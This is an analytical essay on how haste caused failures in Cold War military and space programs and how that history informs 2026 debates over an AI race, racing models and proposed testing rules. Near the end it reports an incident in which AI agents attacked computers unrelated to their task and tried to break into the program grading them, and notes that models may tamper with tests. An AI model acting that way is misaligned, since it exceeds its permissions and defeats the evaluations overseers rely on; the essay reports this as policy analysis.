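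In one of Sagan's examples, Strategic Air Command kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near the base at Thule so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar there. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion might have destroyed the radar and looked like the attack that the crew was there to confirm. The command had added a safeguard without fully considering the new danger it created.

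Organizational interests also explain failures in which tests took place but the results made no difference. Eight of the 20 troubled systems that GAO listed in 1994 went into production even though early operational tests had revealed problems. More time would have helped only if someone had been willing to use it to fix them. GAO's comparison with private companies supports this explanation. The manager of Boeing's 777 program called test problems "gems to be mined" because fixing them early was cheap, whereas the manager of a weapons program could lose funding over them.

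Ding, also a political scientist, thinks both theories start too late, after a system is in use. In a typical military software project, officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the software, and users try it near the end, when it is expensive to change. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions in the concept stage.

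In February 1991, a Patriot missile battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could store only approximately. After the system had run continuously for about 100 hours, the error had grown to roughly a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. Specialists knew of the problem and had written a correction, but it had not reached the battery. They had not expected crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

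Ding attributes this to poor contact between users and developers. The same explanation fits Atlas, whose Air Force crews needed new procedures and simpler documents after the missile was already on alert. Ding also wants users to try software early and often, which complicates the case against early fielding. Early use is much safer when nobody has to depend on the system, as with a trial radar or a satellite whose failure is still acceptable.

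Haste can contribute to the problems these explanations describe. A deadline leaves less time to discover odd interactions, gives managers another reason to ignore bad news, and pushes users' complaints to the end. One way to judge the role of haste in a particular failure is to ask what the same people would have done with more time. More time would probably have made no difference to the 1980 alarms.

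### What haste bought and what it broke

Early fielding may have helped deter a Soviet attack, but this is almost impossible to measure, because the Soviet Union might not have attacked even if the United States had fielded its weapons later. Deterrence depends on what the other side believes. Soviet leaders knew that Polaris submarines were at sea, and they are unlikely to have known that many of the warheads might be duds. Even a badly flawed weapon may therefore have had some value while its flaws stayed secret. Fielding it was also risky, because American leaders were counting on those warheads to work.

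The lessons governments learned are easier to document. Corona's photographs helped end the missile gap scare. If Corona had been delayed a year, the United States would probably have spent another year planning against missiles that did not exist. Early fielding also taught the Air Force a lot about Atlas and the Greenland radar, but it could have learned most of this from trials.

Some harms can be traced to one missing step, and others cannot:

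| Harm | Missing step | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the deaths in the R-16 fire | Clearing the launch pad | Yes |
| Death of the Soyuz 1 cosmonaut | A complete flight without a crew | Very probably |
| THAAD's failed flights | Ground tests of components | Yes, for several of them |
| Moonrise alarm during a real watch | A month's trial of the whole system | Almost certainly |
| Repairs to the second interceptor model | Waiting for a successful test before delivery | It would have avoided much of the cost, but not the fault |
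| W47 duds | Testing a new core, or trying out aged warheads | Perhaps, but the moratorium ruled out the first |
| False alarms of June 1980 | None that a deadline removed | No |

The table leaves out the Apollo 1 fire because there is little evidence that the race made NASA skip the mock-up test. It also leaves out the missing tracker at Thule because a spending ceiling was partly responsible.

The N1 is harder to classify because the Soviet Union skipped building a test stand for the rocket's first stage to save both time and money, and nobody can now say which motive mattered more.

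The steps that would have prevented the clearest harms were short compared with the programs. They would have taken minutes at the R-16's pad and about a month at Thule. Another Soyuz test flight would have taken perhaps several months, whereas the Soviet Union waited eighteen months after the crash before launching another crew.

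## How this history is used in arguments about an AI race

Companies and governments are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and writers on this competition ask how much care the competitors will give up for speed. Some use a mathematical model of racing to answer, while others cite military accidents. In 2026 the head of a leading AI company also proposed acceptance rules for new systems, several of which resemble rules that the Navy and the Pentagon have used for decades.

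### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They designed the model for AI but think it fits any technology race in which arriving first brings a large advantage. It makes these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
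- The team with the highest c − s finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

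s = µ / (en)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). (If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.)

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. When µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the full gap between the most and least capable teams possible. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for this case and some variations.

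| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1 percent for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

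The surprising result is that knowing the teams' relative capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader cuts them when it sees a rival close behind. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful.

### Where the model and the record differ

The model assumes that dropping a precaution saves time, but historically it often didn't. THAAD's managers cut ground tests, and the program finished years late. The model may therefore overstate how much a team gains by cutting safety, though a team that believes in the gain will still cut it.

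Teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues know either nothing or the exact truth. American planners in 1958 confidently forecast a missile gap that never appeared, and accurate satellite photographs later calmed them. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information as a possible refinement, and the missile gap suggests that adding it would change their most striking conclusion.

The model also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally. The R-16 and Soyuz 1 disasters killed people only on the side that had hurried. If each team suffered only from its own disasters, it would have less reason to rush ahead of a careless competitor, and the risks in the table would be lower. False alarms fit the assumption better, since a war started by mistake would have destroyed both sides.

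*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh that changes some of these assumptions. In it, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. Keeping to a slower pace is harder when the firms can't see each other's capabilities. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result, probably because firms that interact repeatedly can reward each other's restraint, but only if they can see it.

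*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, finds that a state that is behind will cut corners if it is very hostile to the leader and close to it in capability. A weaker or less hostile state holds back until it has caught up. People behaved similarly in a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Because the game was deliberately simple, it is better evidence about human reactions than about companies or ministries.

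The number of teams to include in the model is also hard to settle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AI with general abilities, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Only projects with a real chance of winning should count, and there are surely far fewer of those.

### Scharre's case against the phrase "arms race"

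Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst, thinks the competition is dangerous but shouldn't be called an arms race. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses a definition that requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year instead of the usual 4 or 5. One estimate put American defense research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of the defense budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at about 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition".

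He worries that people who believe they are in a race will field systems before testing them. He had argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that this belief was more dangerous to each country than falling behind. He adds that armed forces may tolerate an unreliable system because they are used to accidents, which caused nearly a third of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020.

His historical examples support this only in part:

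- The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, is his main case of skipped testing. The program ran 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the program manager blamed a funding deadline, so this is evidence about haste and not about rivalry.
- Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Rivalry did drive that decision and left both sides worse off, but the harm came from the weapon working.
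- Soviet and Russian submarines have had many more accidents than American ones. Both navies faced the same rivalry, so something else must explain most of the difference.

Soyuz 1 fits his argument better, because fear of the American lead did push managers to skip a complete uncrewed flight. The missile gap supports his point about belief, because the Soviet lead did not exist but belief in it still moved deadlines.

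Others object to the comparison itself. Scharre quotes the researcher Heather Roff, who says talk of an arms race "misrepresents the competition going on among countries", and he compares AI to electricity, which has countless uses besides weapons. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) argues that a mix of competition and cooperation with China would serve the United States better. These are good reasons not to treat all of AI like a missile program. They matter less for a particular military AI system, which has a user, a purpose and a fielding date, much as a radar does.

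*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI race weakens long-established safety-engineering standards for critical systems, and that many AI systems would fail those standards. If so, such talk could do harm even where no race exists.

### Podvig on keeping a human in the loop

American officials have said that AI should not decide when to use nuclear weapons. Podvig agrees that people must stay involved. But in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, he argues that having a human in the loop guarantees little, because people already base such decisions on information that computers have processed.

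He thinks officers gave weight to a faulty display in June 1980 because their procedures assumed that an attack could come at any minute. During the second alarm, they already knew the system was producing errors, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference call ended. The checklists apparently didn't cover what to do when nobody trusted the system. Senate investigators also worried that an enemy might plant false data to cause confusion, and an officer trained to expect that would find it even harder to dismiss a strange reading.

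He then asks the reader to imagine that the display had been an AI program's assessment. In 1980 officers could at least compare the numbers with the radars, but officers who called a higher command center to check the program's assessment might find that nobody there knew how the program had reached it.

Petrov, who stopped a false warning in 1983, is a counterexample, but he had a separate picture to check and knew the software unusually well. Podvig's argument implies that a person without such advantages would add little protection, which seems right. Podvig suspects that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than the technology, and he does not claim that AI makes the problem new.

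### The rules proposed in 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed new laws in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that politics moves far too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted outside testers to check models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He compared this to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers. Anthropic's own framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that laws requiring companies only to publish their safety practices were no longer enough.

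By September, Amodei (2026) wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in a recent incident a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. On September 29, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

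At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions, which apply to the most capable ("frontier") models. Each provision has a rough historical counterpart.

| Proposed rule | Closest historical practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The company assesses risks before training a model or using it internally | NASA's readiness reviews | The company must also publish serious incidents |
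| Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the model | Operational tests under the Pentagon's test office | The Pentagon's rule applies before full production, not before first use |
| Evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's | Safety officials in SUBSAFE reviews | SUBSAFE officials can stop certification; evaluators would check and report |
| The government can block training, internal use or release | SUBSAFE certification | The government must find an unacceptable risk; a submarine stays uncertified until its records are complete |
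| A much stronger model may not help improve future models for 60 to 90 days | No close match | The wait has a fixed length, which an agency could extend |

The power to block matters most, because projects facing a deadline rarely kept expensive safety practices unless someone independent could refuse to proceed. A rival proposal from OpenAI puts more of the burden of proof on the builder. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the company's leaders want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

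A company that uses a new model to build the next one before it understands the first one's faults may carry those faults forward. This is a kind of concurrency, much like the Air Force building missile bases while Atlas missiles were still exploding. The waiting period addresses this risk, but it helps only if someone uses the time to look for faults.

Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and the AI race. Amodei said the wait might grow. He also delayed the main training of the next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

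Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated how much delay these measures would cause. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. These figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

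### Objections to the plan

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. His main argument, which VandeHei and Allen quote, is that a large company with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of testing and paperwork, but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

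The charge is plausible, because large companies do gain when rules burden their competitors. Sacks has a strong point if the law covers modified copies of frontier models, but a weaker one if it covers only the frontier models themselves, since most small developers would then be exempt. Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company using regulation to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite. Self-interest also does not make a warning false, just as the Air Force's interest in its budget did not determine how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

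Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the proposals favor Anthropic, but he wants stronger government enforcement. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have power because the state sends them. He argued that voluntary evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check Enron before its collapse, and that poorly paid ones would soon apply for jobs at the company they were evaluating. The November plan would partly address this with a legal requirement. It still matters who would pay the evaluators, because even a legally required office can be weakened. The Pentagon's test office lost much of its staff in 2025 although it kept its legal duties.

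Other critics find Amodei's plan far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Mowshowitz doubts Amodei's belief that careful management can make the risks very small.

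Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe may take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would pause AI research to seek an international agreement. Their disagreement resembles the old dispute over missile deadlines because it depends on how close the rival is and how long the missing safety work will take, and neither side can yet measure these very well.

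### Copies, updates and private owners

A company that runs its model on its own computers can correct a fault for every user at once, whereas the Air Force had to send mechanics to each missile. Fixing a model should therefore cost much less than retrofitting missiles did, and fielding an imperfect version may do less harm. This advantage disappears once people can download the model, because the company cannot recall the copies.

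Identical copies of an AI model also share every fault, as the interceptors with the same guidance unit did, so a thousand copies may all make the same mistake at once. Testing randomly chosen copies, as the Air Force does with Minuteman missiles, would reveal no more than testing one, since there is no badly assembled copy to find. Each update may create a new design, so a long run of good results with the old version is weaker evidence about the new one.

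Testers can run an AI model thousands of times, whereas the missile defense program managed about one intercept attempt a year. In principle, this solves the problem of small samples. But many passes are weak evidence if the system can recognize or tamper with the test. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the agents tried to break into the equipment that scored their tests, a problem missile testers never faced.

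The biggest difference from the military programs may be that an AI company owns the model it builds and decides for itself when to release it. In the military programs, a separate user, such as Strategic Air Command or the Soviet armed forces, had to accept the system from its builder, though political leaders often pressed the user to say yes. An AI company can also use a model in its own research before any outsider has seen it. A rule that applied only at release would come after that first use, so the November plan also covers training and internal use. According to VandeHei and Allen, Congress had passed no such law eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.
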